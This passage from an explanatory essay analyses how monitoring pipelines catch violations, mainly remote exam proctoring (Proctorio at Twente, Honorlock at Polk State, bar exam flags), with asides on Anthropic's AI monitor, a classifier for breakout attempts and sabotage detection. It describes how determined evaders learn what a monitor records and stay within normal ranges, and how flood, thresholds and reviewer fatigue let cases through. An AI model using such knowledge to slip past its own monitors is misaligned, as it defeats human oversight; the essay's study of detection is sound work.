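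The newsletter has a better case in its other objections, which are about how unusual the cheaters were. They were computer science students, they could plan together, and they may have volunteered because they wanted to beat the software. Bergmans and colleagues acknowledge all of this. Ordinary cheaters are probably less skilled, so the software's sensitivity is probably higher for them, and a confidence interval doesn't account for that difference.

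Two of the objections seem weaker. Since nothing was at stake, the cheaters may have been calmer than real cheaters and so harder to detect. But the students who acted nervously didn't reach the flagging level either, so real nerves probably wouldn't have changed the result. The Cheat Sheet also criticises the researchers for steering the cheaters towards technical methods. They did this because an earlier informal test had suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect traditional ones. If that was right, including more traditional cheating would not have made the software look better. One of the six cheaters mainly used methods that required no technical skill, and neither Proctorio nor the reviewer detected the cheating. But nobody tried the crudest methods, such as openly working with a friend sitting next to them, which the researchers think the software would easily detect.

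The results are also several years old. The newsletter's author says proctoring companies have since become better at detecting the method most of the cheaters used, but gives no detection rates.

When the technology site Motherboard asked Proctorio about the experiment in 2022, a spokesman, David Lux, pointed to three other studies with larger samples from more disciplines. The Twente sample was small and came from one discipline. But according to Motherboard, none of the three studies was a controlled experiment or tried to find out whether the software catches cheaters. They used surveys or statistical models to study how much students cheat and what they think of proctoring. In a later blog post, *Setting the Record Straight*, Proctorio accepts that its product is not "cheat-proof".

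The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that Bergmans and colleagues drew in 2021, that Proctorio can't reliably detect the technical cheating that computer science students come up with. It provides little evidence about Proctorio's sensitivity to ordinary cheating by ordinary students.

### Why cheating goes unflagged

Some cheating happens outside what the system records. The Twente reviewers noted that a laptop camera shows nothing from the chest down. They also found the room scans of little use, because students moved the camera too fast or left out the desk. Neither different settings nor a more careful reviewer can recover evidence that was never recorded. The school can only record more, which students will find more intrusive, or control the room.

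In other cases the recording contains a trace of the cheating, but honest students leave the same trace. Proctorio marked the unusual screen resolution of several Twente cheaters as an abnormality, but it did the same for many honest students. It also marked a lot of ordinary outside noise, but did not mark the sound as abnormal for the cheaters who were getting help by voice. Such signals have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so stricter settings would flag honest students at nearly the same rate as these cheaters.

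For three of the six cheaters, the researchers found no combination of settings that would have moved the student into the top 20%. They inferred that these students could never be caught using the data Proctorio collects. That inference is slightly too strong, because their search covered only ways of weighting the measurements Proctorio already makes. Different software might still find something in the same recording.

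A cheater can also adapt to the monitor by learning what it measures and staying within the normal range. At least one of the Twente cheaters did this deliberately. Sensitivity therefore depends on what cheaters know as well as on the software. A monitor that flags 60% of cheaters in its first year may flag far fewer once students have shared what they've learned, even if the software doesn't change. An update may raise the rate again for a while. Bergmans and colleagues concede that real cheaters may be less likely than their volunteers to seek each other out, but say they had heard anecdotally of students doing so before real online tests.

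It is hard to give one number for a proctoring system's sensitivity because it depends on who is cheating. A test with volunteers who know nothing about the software will overestimate sensitivity to experienced cheaters, while a test with six computer scientists who plan together will underestimate it for most students. Separate rates for different kinds of cheater would be better, but measuring them requires many more volunteers.

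### A hired test taker at Polk State

In early 2024, two employees of Polk State College in Florida tested whether a contract-cheating company could get past the college's proctoring software, Honorlock. Lecturers there had worried that such companies could take exams for students, and the college allowed the experiment. Inside Higher Ed reported that Katie Ragsdale, an instructional designer, agreed to pay a company $250 to take a real College Algebra exam for her. She showed her ID, scanned the room and then pretended to work in front of the camera while somebody else answered the questions, and she got an A.

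Honorlock did flag the session, but for the wrong reason. Ragsdale was bored and looking around, so the software flagged her for a check on whether she was talking to someone else in the room, which she wasn't. Kimberly Hess, the mathematics professor who gave the exam, was part of the experiment, but she said she would have reviewed the video even if she hadn't known about the experiment. She would have seen a student alone in a room looking bored, and would presumably have cleared her.

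This session counts as a success under the definition of sensitivity, because it was a real violation and the software flagged it. It would almost certainly count as a miss under the end-to-end detection rate, which is the share of real violations that the software flags and human reviewers then uphold. The two rates can differ greatly when a monitor produces many flags. Software that flags 36% of sessions because of noise and glances will also flag about 36% of the sessions with a kind of cheating it cannot observe. Its measured sensitivity to that cheating is about 36%, but its flags point reviewers to the noise and glances instead.

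The company that helped the supposed student cheat posed a greater risk to her than the software did. When a payment was delayed, the company threatened to send the college proof that she had cheated, and posted messages and pictures on her friends' Facebook pages.

The college found that this method did not work on campus because its network blocks remote helpers of this kind. Ragsdale also paid $180 to a self-described tutor who claimed to be able to get past another service, ProctorU. The tutor failed three times, twice on campus and once elsewhere, so the college's network can't have caused all of the failures. Two hired helpers are too few to estimate how often professionals succeed, and the college doesn't know how many of its students hire them. Its director of online learning, J. Cody Moyer, thought students were much more likely to be giving their login details to a cousin.

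Honorlock responded that all proctoring companies know about hired services of this kind, and that examples like this one help it decide what to research. It also said that its combination of AI monitoring and human review was the best example of using several checks. The Polk State exam had both available, but the video did not contain the relevant evidence.

### The careless and the determined

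The Twente reviewers caught only one cheater, whose plan had visibly gone wrong. The violations that the State Bar of California upheld included having food in the room and leaving the camera's view. Monitoring seems to work best against people who haven't thought about it much. That is what one would expect, since people who cheat on impulse may do it in full view of the camera, while those who prepare can find out what the system records and what it counts as suspicious.

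In a made-up example, 90 of every 100 cheaters are careless and 10 are determined, and the monitor flags 60% of the careless ones but only 5% of the determined ones. It flags 54.5% of cheaters overall, but the determined ones make up 21% of those it misses and less than 1% of those it flags. A school that studies its confirmed cases to learn how students cheat will therefore learn almost entirely about the careless ones. Adjusting the software to match those cases could then make it even worse at finding the determined ones.

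How much this matters depends on the harm that determined cheaters do. In a university course, one undeserved grade is about as bad as another, so a monitor that catches most careless cheaters would be very useful. But a company that finds a way past the software can sell that method to any number of customers. For a licensing exam, where the stakes are high enough for people to pay for such help, how often the software catches these customers may matter more than how often it catches cheaters overall.

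Proctoring software may catch some careless cheaters but very few determined ones. The evidence for the second claim is better. Nobody at Twente cheated casually, so that test doesn't show how often the software catches careless cheating. At the University of Louisville, Respondus Monitor gave a medium or high priority to only a third of the 12 students whose possible cheating a human could see on camera. With so few students, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%.

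Many test takers also believe they could still cheat. For *Re-Examining the Examiners* (2026), Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues repeated the 2020 survey by Balash and colleagues in 2024, with 127 people in the United States who had taken remotely proctored exams. Respondents were much more accepting of the software than in 2020, and the share who saw a reasonable trade-off between privacy and exam integrity rose from 41% to 77%. But their agreement that they could still cheat, or that proctoring made cheating less likely, did not change significantly. One participant thought it was easy to cheat "without somebody directly watching you and your environment".

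Hutchinson and colleagues treat the software's failure to stop cheating as one reason to question whether it is worthwhile. Their survey can't establish that failure, since people who believe they could cheat may be wrong, and most of them will never try. The comparison over time is also rough, because about 72% of participants in 2020 were aged 18 to 24, compared with fewer than 10% in the new sample, and a change can be real without being statistically significant in samples of this size. Perhaps more informative about missed cheating is the survey's finding that the monitoring methods people had encountered, such as webcam recording or eye tracking, had not changed significantly. If exam software still records roughly the same things as in 2020, it probably still can't observe much of what it couldn't observe then.

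### Exam bodies return to test centres

Some organisations that run high-stakes exams have decided that they can't secure them remotely. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global accountancy body with more than 500,000 students, has held its scheduled exams in test centres since March 2026, with remote exams only in countries where it has no centre. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* attributes the change to concern about the security of remote exams as technology evolves. ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that cheating systems were becoming more sophisticated faster than safeguards could keep up, as quoted in The Hans India's *ACCA Ends Online Exams Over AI Cheating Concerns*. The change was fairly easy for ACCA, since the vast majority of its students already took their exams in centres.

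Moving to test centres was a bigger step for the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. In August 2025, 39% of the 26,559 test takers took it remotely, according to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*. Since August 2026, test takers have had to go to a test centre unless they have certain medical needs or live far away. The decision followed a scandal over cheating services in mainland China, where the Law School Admission Council (LSAC) suspended the online test after October 2025.

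Krinsky wrote in LSAC's *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* that about 40% of test takers were remote, but they accounted for most score holds, in which LSAC delays a result for reasons of test integrity. If "most" means at least half, a remote test taker was at least 1.5 times as likely as one in a centre to have a score held. A hold isn't proof of cheating, and LSAC may scrutinise remote tests more closely, so this is weak evidence about how much more cheating there was among remote test takers.

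The remote LSAT had live human proctors. Its withdrawal therefore suggests that what a home recording misses is a problem for people watching in real time, not just for automated flags.

The Association of Social Work Boards (ASWB), which runs the licensing exams for American social workers, gave up on remote testing even more quickly. ASWB's *Online proctoring pilot suspended for Social Work Licensing Exams* (2026) describes a four-month pilot that ended on July 31, 2026, after a single known cheating attempt. The security systems detected the attempt and the proctor stopped the exam at once, but the association said the incident raised broader concerns about the security of remote exams. A detected attempt is evidence that people are trying to cheat, and the association had no way to count attempts that nobody noticed.

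Not everyone is moving in this direction. The UK Home Office wants a "fully remote" English test for its immigration system, to replace tests in centres. IELTS, the largest English testing service, pulled out of the bidding in March 2026 because of security concerns, as Times Higher Education's *IELTS pulls Home Office bid over remote testing security fears* (2026) reported. It argued that the most secure tests combine people and digital tools with full control over the test environment. (IELTS already tests people in person, so it has a commercial interest in this view.)

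These organisations probably know much more than the public about how people cheat on their exams, and they accepted extra cost or lost business to avoid remote testing. Their decisions are evidence that they expect to miss too much cheating if they test remotely. But they have given reasons rather than detection rates, so their decisions don't show how much cheating the software missed.

Test centres can miss cheating too, and Krinsky called in-centre testing "not a panacea". In November 2026 Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, wrote to exam boards about the misuse of wearable technology. Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026) reports that the boards must train invigilators to deal with it before the following summer's exams. Organisers control the desk, the computer and the room at a test centre, but they still depend on an invigilator to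 recognise a device that may look like ordinary glasses.

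## How much the flag threshold decides

Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters at Twente because none reached a suspicion score of 60. Lowering the cut-off to 36, where the medium band begins by default, would have flagged three of the cheaters and six of the 24 honest students. A reviewer would then have had to tell the two groups apart.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this trade-off with a test for glaucoma. Diseased eyes tend to have higher internal pressure than healthy ones, but the ranges overlap. In the paper's example, healthy eyes measure between 0 and 40 units and diseased eyes between 10 and 50. A doctor who treats readings of 30 or more as positive will wrongly flag some healthy people and miss some sick ones. Lowering the threshold to 20 finds more of the sick but wrongly flags more of the healthy. No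 threshold avoids both errors, because readings between 10 and 40 can come from either kind of eye.

### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the results of every possible threshold. To draw it, one lowers the threshold step by step from the highest score, plotting sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the monitor flags nobody, and ends in the top right, where it flags everybody. A score unrelated to cheating gives a straight diagonal line between these corners. With a good score, the curve rises steeply at first because the highest scores belong mostly to cheaters.

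Bergmans and colleagues published enough scores to calculate some points on this curve for Twente. The table uses the default settings and each student's highest score.

| Flag threshold | Cheaters flagged (of 6) | Honest students flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| 48 | 1 (17%) | 2 (8%) |
| 36 | 3 (50%) | 6 (25%) |
| 25 | 5 (83%) | 13 (54%) |
| 13 | 6 (100%) | 23 (96%) |

The likelihood ratio is 2 at thresholds of 48 and 36, about 1.5 at 25, and close to 1 at 13. The university would have had to flag all but one of the honest students to catch every cheater.

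People often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen violator has a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent person. For Twente, that chance is the 59% from the previous section, so the curve runs only a little above the diagonal.

With a cut-off of 25, the researchers could have reported a sensitivity of 83% instead of zero from the same recordings. That figure would have looked excellent but been at least as misleading, because a sensitivity means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

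Lowering a threshold also tends to add flags that are less likely to be correct than the existing ones. In a breast cancer example from Swets and colleagues, a strict threshold detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women, while a lenient one detects 95% and wrongly flags 50%. If an exam monitor had the same rates and 50 of 1,000 students cheated, the strict threshold would flag 40 cheaters and 190 honest students. The lenient one would add seven or eight cheaters and 285 honest students, so fewer than 3% of the additional flags would be correct, compared with 5% if a reviewer picked students at random from the whole class.

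Moving the threshold only moves the monitor along its curve. A better curve requires scores that overlap less, which means either recording something new or making better use of what is already recorded. Swets and colleagues recommend choosing the weights statistically, using past cases with known outcomes to measure how strongly each piece of information predicts the answer. Proctorio lets its customers choose the weights. In a letter to US senators, Proctorio (2021) gave the example of a customer who gives heavy website use a lot of weight and frequent glances away from the screen very little. This is more transparent than a secret formula, but instructors rarely have past cases with known outcomes, so they mostly have to guess.

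### Retuning the software at Twente

The Twente researchers knew the outcomes and used them to look for better settings. Unlike a lower threshold, new weights can change the order of students on the list, so they can in principle improve the curve.

The researchers first made two stricter profiles to catch the known cheaters without accusing the honest students. One gave more weight to sound, while the other gave more weight to typing and copy-and-paste and counted unusual mouse movement, scrolling and clicking as abnormalities. At a cut-off of 60, either profile would have flagged three of the six cheaters and three of the 24 honest students. The default profile needed a cut-off of 36 to flag three cheaters, and also flagged six honest students.

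Nearly all of that apparent improvement is at the top of the list. The area under the curve rose only from 59% to 63% with the sound profile and to 60% with the typing profile. Bergmans and colleagues also point out that these profiles are not neutral, since they built them around people they knew to be cheating. Settings fitted to those six cheaters would probably do worse on another class.

They then looked for separate settings for each cheater that would put that student in the top 20% of suspicion levels, the group that Eindhoven advises reviewing. One cheater was already in that group under the default profile. A second entered it when they doubled the weight on sound and counted unusual sound levels as an abnormality, and a third when they counted keystrokes, unusual mouse movement and unusual clicking. Even with these settings, the second and third cheaters scored just under 50.

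No settings worked for the other three. One student's head and eye movements were too similar to everyone else's. For another, even the strictest settings produced at most two abnormalities. The cheater with the lowest score ranked 38th out of 40 attempts under the default and typing profiles, and last under the sound profile.

The two cheaters who could be moved up would probably have escaped anyway, because a reviewer had already looked at each of their recordings and cleared them. Their default scores were above 30, so the review plan called for watching the whole recording. If the university had adopted one of the stricter profiles and reviewed the top fifth, its sensitivity would have gone from one in six to three in six. If the reviewers had reached the same verdicts, they would still have caught only one cheater. (A higher score might have made them more suspicious of these two students,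 but presumably also of the honest students with high scores.)

### When flags outnumber reviews

The share of violators that a pipeline catches is the product of three numbers:

end-to-end detection rate = sensitivity × share reviewed × share upheld

All three shares count only real violators. The share reviewed is the fraction of flagged violators whose cases a reviewer opens, and the share upheld is the fraction of those reviewed who the reviewer decides broke the rules. With a stricter profile at Twente, the calculation would be 3/6 × 3/3 × 1/3, or 1/6.

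A lower threshold raises sensitivity, but if the school can't do more reviews, the share of flagged sessions that get reviewed may fall by as much or more. Suppose there are 1,000 exam sessions, 20 of them with violations, and the school can review only 50. Reviewers uphold half of the real violations they look at. A strict threshold flags 50 sessions, 8 of them with violations. A loose threshold on the same suspicion score flags 400, 16 of them with violations, but the school can still review only 50.

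| | Violators flagged | Violators reviewed | Violators caught | End-to-end detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold, all 50 flags reviewed | 8 | 8 | 4 | 40% × 100% × 50% = 20% |
| Loose threshold, 50 flags reviewed at random | 16 | 2 | 1 | 80% × 12.5% × 50% = 5% |
| Loose threshold, top 50 flags reviewed | 16 | 8 | 4 | 80% × 50% × 50% = 20% |

The loose threshold has twice the sensitivity of the strict one, but with random review it catches a quarter as many violators. If the reviewers start with the highest scores instead, they check the same 50 sessions that the strict threshold would have flagged and catch the same four people. The result would be the same if the threshold flagged 100 sessions or all 1,000. When reviewers check a fixed number of sessions in order of score, the threshold makes no difference unless it is so strict that it flags fewer sessions than they can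 check.

The order of the list, the number of reviews and the skill of the reviewers do make a difference. If a better signal put 12 violators in the top 50 instead of 8, the school would catch 6. If the reviewers recognised every violation they saw, it would catch 8. Reviewing all 400 flags would also catch 8, but would take eight times as much work.

All this assumes that reviewers have a ranking and follow it. A monitor that outputs only yes or no gives them nothing to sort by, and one with a few broad categories, such as Respondus Monitor's low, medium and high priorities, allows only a rough ordering. Anthropic has published the number of positives from its monitor but no scores, so an outsider can't tell whether its staff could review the highest-scoring cases first. Reviewers who take cases in the order they arrive are also, in effect, choosing at random.

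When Tilburg University in the Netherlands first used Proctorio for exams, cases arrived faster than people could judge them. *Three thousand official reports and a general pardon*, an article on the university's news site, Univers, describes the process. An invigilator looked at each irregularity the software had registered, dismissed the trivial ones and wrote an official report on the rest for an examination board. The university issued 3,425 of these reports in 2020, compared with 408 in 2019. The board of the economics and management school had to assess each case individually, and students sometimes waited a month just to hear that they had been reported.

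Eventually the board gave up on the backlog and declared a general pardon, which made exams valid for all students who still had no result by a certain date. According to Univers, the pardon applied regardless of how serious a case looked. The share upheld among the pardoned students was therefore zero, however well founded the flags were.

The chair of the law school's examination board said that the vast majority of cases were false alarms, such as when sunlight on an identity card kept the camera from reading it. She didn't think the university could relax its individual checks, because failing to show an ID can also be a sign of serious fraud. The economics school instead made the software less sensitive to certain sounds, and the chair of its board said that, judging by the numbers, this had worked. The change evidently saved work, but we can't tell from a drop in reports whether it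 also let more cheaters through, because that depends on how often those sounds came from cheating.

### The same vendor in different states

In California, 36% of remote bar examinees were flagged and 4.8% received a notice. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE, 2020), which supplied testing materials, reported that 20 jurisdictions gave the remote exam to about 30,000 people on 5 and 6 October 2020, with ExamSoft as the technology vendor. The Bar Examiner's *COVID-19* lists New York, Texas and Tennessee among these jurisdictions. ABA Journal obtained Tennessee's numbers and later asked several states how many examinees they had pursued.

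| State | Remote examinees | Examinees pursued | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8,920 | 432 received notices | 4.8% |
| New York | 5,150 | 13 investigated | 0.25% |
| Texas | 1,116 | fewer than 20 received notices | under 1.8% |
| Tennessee | 677 | 6 had scores withheld | 0.9% |

California's rate was 19 times New York's. At California's rate, New York would have pursued about 250 people.

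The states counted slightly different things. California sent notices before making any finding, and examinees could respond in writing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninety Percent of Suspected Cheaters Cleared by California Bar* (2020), the State Bar upheld a notice only if there was "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation. A state that did more of its review before contacting anyone would have sent fewer notices, even if it punished just as many people. Florida, which also held an online exam that October, told ABA Journal that its staff reviewed every video the vendor flagged and could then concentrate on a relatively small number of cases.

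But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the final outcomes also differ. California upheld violations against 47 people, or 0.53% of its remote examinees. New York had cleared nine of its 13 cases and four were pending, so it could uphold violations against at most 0.08% of its examinees.

Greg Sarab, the head of Extegrity, another maker of bar exam software, suggested that the states had different standards. Some may have sent notices for behaviour that others considered harmless, such as a glance away from the screen. This is plausible, since ExamSoft left it to each jurisdiction to define a violation and the NCBE left each to do its own review. California's rules were strict in at least some respects. Its list of possible infractions included having coffee or water in the room, according to Bloomberg Tax. If New York allowed a glass of water, its reviewers could dismiss a case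 that California's had to pursue.

Accounts also differ on how carefully California reviewed flags before sending notices. Erin Joyce, a lawyer for some of the examinees, said the State Bar had sent the notices without any human review to save time. The State Bar said staff had reviewed the flagged videos first. Before the exam, the State Bar of California (2020) had promised at least four human reviews of every flagged issue before a final decision, two by ExamSoft's proctoring partners and two by its own reviewers. So it could have sent a notice partway through those reviews without breaking its promise.

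The alternative explanation is that the software flagged far fewer people in New York. The share of examinees pursued is the share flagged multiplied by the share of flagged people whom reviewers pursue. In California this was 35.8% × 13.5%, or 4.8%. For New York we know only the product, 0.25%, because neither the state nor ExamSoft would tell Bloomberg Tax how many people the software flagged. If it flagged the same share of examinees as in California, New York's reviewers pursued only 0.7% of flagged people. If New York's reviewers pursued the same share of flagged people as California's, the software flagged only 1.9% of examinees. Combinations of rates between these two cases would also fit.

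Different review standards seem more likely to explain most of the gap. The states used the same vendor on the same two days, and New Yorkers probably didn't look away from their screens 19 times less often. But the settings may have differed, and "flagged" may include flags made by people as well as software. According to EFF, ExamSoft told the Senate that its partners' human proctors also flag anomalies, so a difference between proctoring teams could look like a difference in the software's threshold. The question can't be settled without the initial flag counts, broken down by whether a person or the software made each flag.

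Whichever explanation is right, knowing which company's software a state used would not have told an examinee much about the risk of being accused.

### Where the threshold matters

The flag threshold matters most when the software acts on a flag without waiting for a person to review it. A false positive then does harm immediately, and no reviewer can compensate for a badly chosen threshold by checking the highest-ranked flags first.

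Some of Proctorio's checks before an exam come close to this. If the software fails to detect a student's face, the student may need a support agent to override it. Proctorio told the senators that the average wait for an agent in 2020 was about 12.4 seconds. With a wait that short, a false block is a nuisance, but if no agent were available, the student could miss the exam.

The State Bar of California chose not to let its face-matching software block anyone. It told the American Civil Liberties Union that applicants could continue the exam while a person investigated a mismatch. This was probably wise, because the package that Burgess and colleagues tested failed to match two photos of the same person 11.5% of the time on average. A blocking check with that error rate would have stopped about 1,000 of the 8,920 remote examinees at the first photo. Anthropic's classifier for attempts to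 break out of a testing environment does block actions before a human sees them, so its threshold directly determines how much legitimate work it interrupts.

Live monitoring also needs a threshold, because the software can't rank current cases against later ones. In Proctorio's Live Pop-In service, the software notifies a human proctor of suspicious behaviour during the exam, and the proctor can step in. The software has to decide whether to notify someone at 10:15, even though a more suspicious case may come up at 10:40. If the threshold is too low, the proctors may be busy with a false alarm, such as a barking dog, when that case comes up, and if it is too high, they sit idle while someone cheats.

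Another case is a school or company with enough reviewers to read as many flags as it likes. It then has to decide where to stop. In the example with 1,000 sessions, suppose that each review takes 3.6 minutes, as in ProctorU's estimate:

| Sessions, from the highest score down | Violators among them | Violators caught | Review time | Time per violator caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 8 | 4 | 3 hours | 45 minutes |
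| Next 350 | 8 | 4 | 21 hours | 5.25 hours |
| Last 600 | 4 | 2 | 36 hours | 18 hours |

A lecturer would probably stop after the first 50. A licensing body might accept five hours to keep one cheater out of a profession. An AI company looking for serious sabotage might well be willing to spend 18 hours or far more. Swets and colleagues' general rule is that the threshold should be more lenient when violations are more common and when catching them matters more. False positives are a reason to make it stricter, because they distress the people wrongly accused and take up reviewers' time.

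Thresholds also matter if they determine how closely a reviewer looks. Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker with several possible responses can set two or three thresholds at once. The Twente review plan did this by basing the level of review on the score. Of the six cheaters, three had scores that required a full viewing. Two scored 25, so the reviewer was to look only at the marked peaks, and one scored 13 and was due only a spot check. A spot check gave the reviewer hardly any chance of finding the cheating, though a closer review might have missed it too.

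The threshold for marking individual moments can have the same effect within a single recording. HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht's *F.A.Q* tells students that its reviewers look only at the moments when Proctorio detected abnormal behaviour. Under that rule, a reviewer could check every marked moment for a student at the top of the list and still miss cheating that happened in an unmarked one. More sensitive settings would show the reviewer more of the recording but bring back some of the viewing time the software was supposed to save.

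## Unread flags, deferential reviewers and fatigue

The number of violators a pipeline catches depends on whether someone opens the flagged cases and what that person decides. People who call human review a rubber stamp may mean that nobody opens the flagged cases, that reviewers accept flags without weighing the evidence, that they dismiss flags out of habit because most are false, or that they work carefully but look only at the moments the software marked.

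Unopened cases and habitual dismissals let cheaters go, while deference to flags gets honest students accused. Fixing one problem can worsen another. If a university warns its lecturers that most flags are false, they will probably defer less but dismiss more.

### Flags that nobody opens

When ProctorU withdrew its automated-only service in May 2021, it said schools reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its software had flagged. ProctorU added that a University of Iowa audit had found that faculty reviewed 14% of the sessions Proctorio flagged.

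The audit itself is less damning. *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online* (Miller, 2020) reports that the auditors looked at online courses from autumn 2019. The university's department for online education had offered to review Proctorio's alerts for instructors, and 73% of instructors had declined. Only 14% of the alerts in their courses were reviewed. The department reviewed more than 90% of the alerts in the other 27% of instructors' courses. If both groups had about the same number of alerts per instructor, the university reviewed roughly a third of all alerts.

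Both figures, which were shares of sessions, changed again when Inside Higher Ed reported them as shares of instructors, saying that about 10% of faculty members review the video and that 14% did so at Iowa. A review rate of 11% of flagged sessions could mean that one instructor in nine reviews everything and the rest review nothing, or that every instructor checks only the few highest scores. The second possibility is much less worrying, because the highest scores can contain a disproportionate share of the violators, as in the earlier example with 400 flags. ProctorU did not say which sessions the schools had opened.

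ProctorU also had a reason to publicise a low number because it was moving these customers to its human proctoring. Its founder, Jarrod Morgan, later called the kind of monitoring software that Proctorio sells "unacceptable", in a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces. But the 11% was also an embarrassing admission about ProctorU's own product, which Morgan said a significant number of colleges had bought. The Iowa auditors, who had no product to sell, found a similar rate among instructors left to do the work themselves.

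The Iowa courses ran before the pandemic, so the rush to online teaching can't explain the unread alerts. A more likely reason is that reviewing was an extra task for lecturers but part of the job for the department. The instructors who declined help may also have differed in other ways, such as using Proctorio only for minor quizzes or only to discourage cheating. The university then made departmental review the default. The Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2020) lists consistent review of Proctorio alerts among the auditors' recommendations. The 2022 report of the same title marks the follow-up as closed but gives no new review rate.

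The share of cheaters caught depends heavily on how many flags reviewers open. Suppose the software flags 80% of cheaters and reviewers uphold half of the real violations they see. If reviewers open 14% of the flags at random, the process catches 80% × 14% × 50%, or 5.6%, of cheaters. Opening 90% of the flags raises that to 36%. If reviewers still opened only 14%, software that flagged every cheater would raise it only to 7%.

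An unread flag can also hurt a student if the instructor acts on it anyway. Morgan told Inside Higher Ed that it would be unreasonable and unfair to punish students without looking at the video. EFF went further and wrote that this had clearly been happening, "perhaps the majority of the time". The review rates show only that most flags went unread, and an instructor who never opens the report may never punish anyone either. The Iowa auditors worried instead that misconduct would go undetected. Both problems probably occur, but neither review rate measures how often.

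EFF's other charge is more convincing. It accuses proctoring companies of advertising automated detection to customers and then, when critics point to false flags, replying that only the school makes decisions. Schools often pass that responsibility on to instructors. Chico State's *Proctorio Faculty FAQ*, for example, tells them to review flagged activity in context after each assessment. But at Iowa, most instructors' alerts went unread. A contract that assigns responsibility for review doesn't give anyone the time to do it. EFF wants every company to publish how many videos people review and how many flags they dismiss. ProctorU's 11% figure suggests that at least some companies already have the data.

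### Agreeing with the flag

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to overlook what it does not flag. The Twente experiment could not show whether exam reviewers defer to a high score, because Proctorio gave no one a high score. The best evidence comes from radiology, where researchers can compare a reader's judgment with a known answer.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. In fact the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms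 that readers rated correctly:

| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so someone checking only those cases might have concluded that experience didn't matter. Even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestions were wrong.

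The review praises the design for comparing each reader with themselves, but warns against applying the percentages directly to practice. The simulated system started with a run of correct results, and few proctoring systems will seem that reliable to a reviewer. A lecturer who has opened ten flags and found that each was triggered by a sneeze has little reason to trust the next one.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment closer to false flagging, in which software marks something harmless as a problem. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On the scans where the AI made a false finding, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating 63% of the time without AI and 23% of the time when they saw the finding. The rate fell from 60% to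 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

So experience protected participants fully in one experiment and partly in the other. The aneurysm result comes from 30 ratings per group, presumably from only three people, so it can't rule out a moderate effect on experts. Still, both experiments found the largest effect among beginners, and most lecturers are beginners at reviewing exam recordings. They may do it twice a year, and nobody tells them afterwards whether they were right.

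A flag can also make reviewers more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. They changed the category sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. A lecturer who already suspects a student may likewise treat a high suspicion score as confirmation without finding anything new in the recording.

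Reviewers who defer to the flags would also pass on any inequality in them, such as the one the Louisville study found between students with darker and lighter skin. A reviewer who judged each recording on its merits would remove much of that gap.

### Dismissing flags by habit

Doctors have had this problem for decades with software that warns them about drug interactions and similar risks. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of the research, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

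A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 93% of flags are false, as in the California illustration, a reviewer who dismisses all of them without looking is right 93% of the time. In the AI monitoring example, where fewer than one flag in 1,000 was correct, the same reviewer would be right more than 99.9% of the time but miss every real case. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of reviewers, because it doesn't show whether they still recognise the rare real case.

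Alarm fatigue is the claim that false alarms make this worse by slowing or weakening people's responses to all alarms. It could work in at least two ways. People may become numb to an alert after seeing it many times, or they may have too many alerts to think about at once. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, tried to tell these apart using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder in the same patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But when the clinic introduced new reminders, acceptance did not decline over the following months, as it should have if people were gradually going numb.

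This was an observational study of doctors, so it is limited evidence about exams. But if the finding carries over, the number of marked moments in one recording may matter more than how many years a lecturer has used the software. A lecturer might overlook a marked phone in a session that also has forty marked glances.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without false alarms, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

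Fleck and Mitroff got nearly the same result in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), but most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their answers. Twenty people looked for tools among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and other objects. Ten of them missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 19% when a tenth did, and 31% when only 2% did. The other ten could press a key to correct their previous answer, and they missed 4%, 10% and 10%. In many of the misses, people had seen the tool but had already pressed the button for "no".

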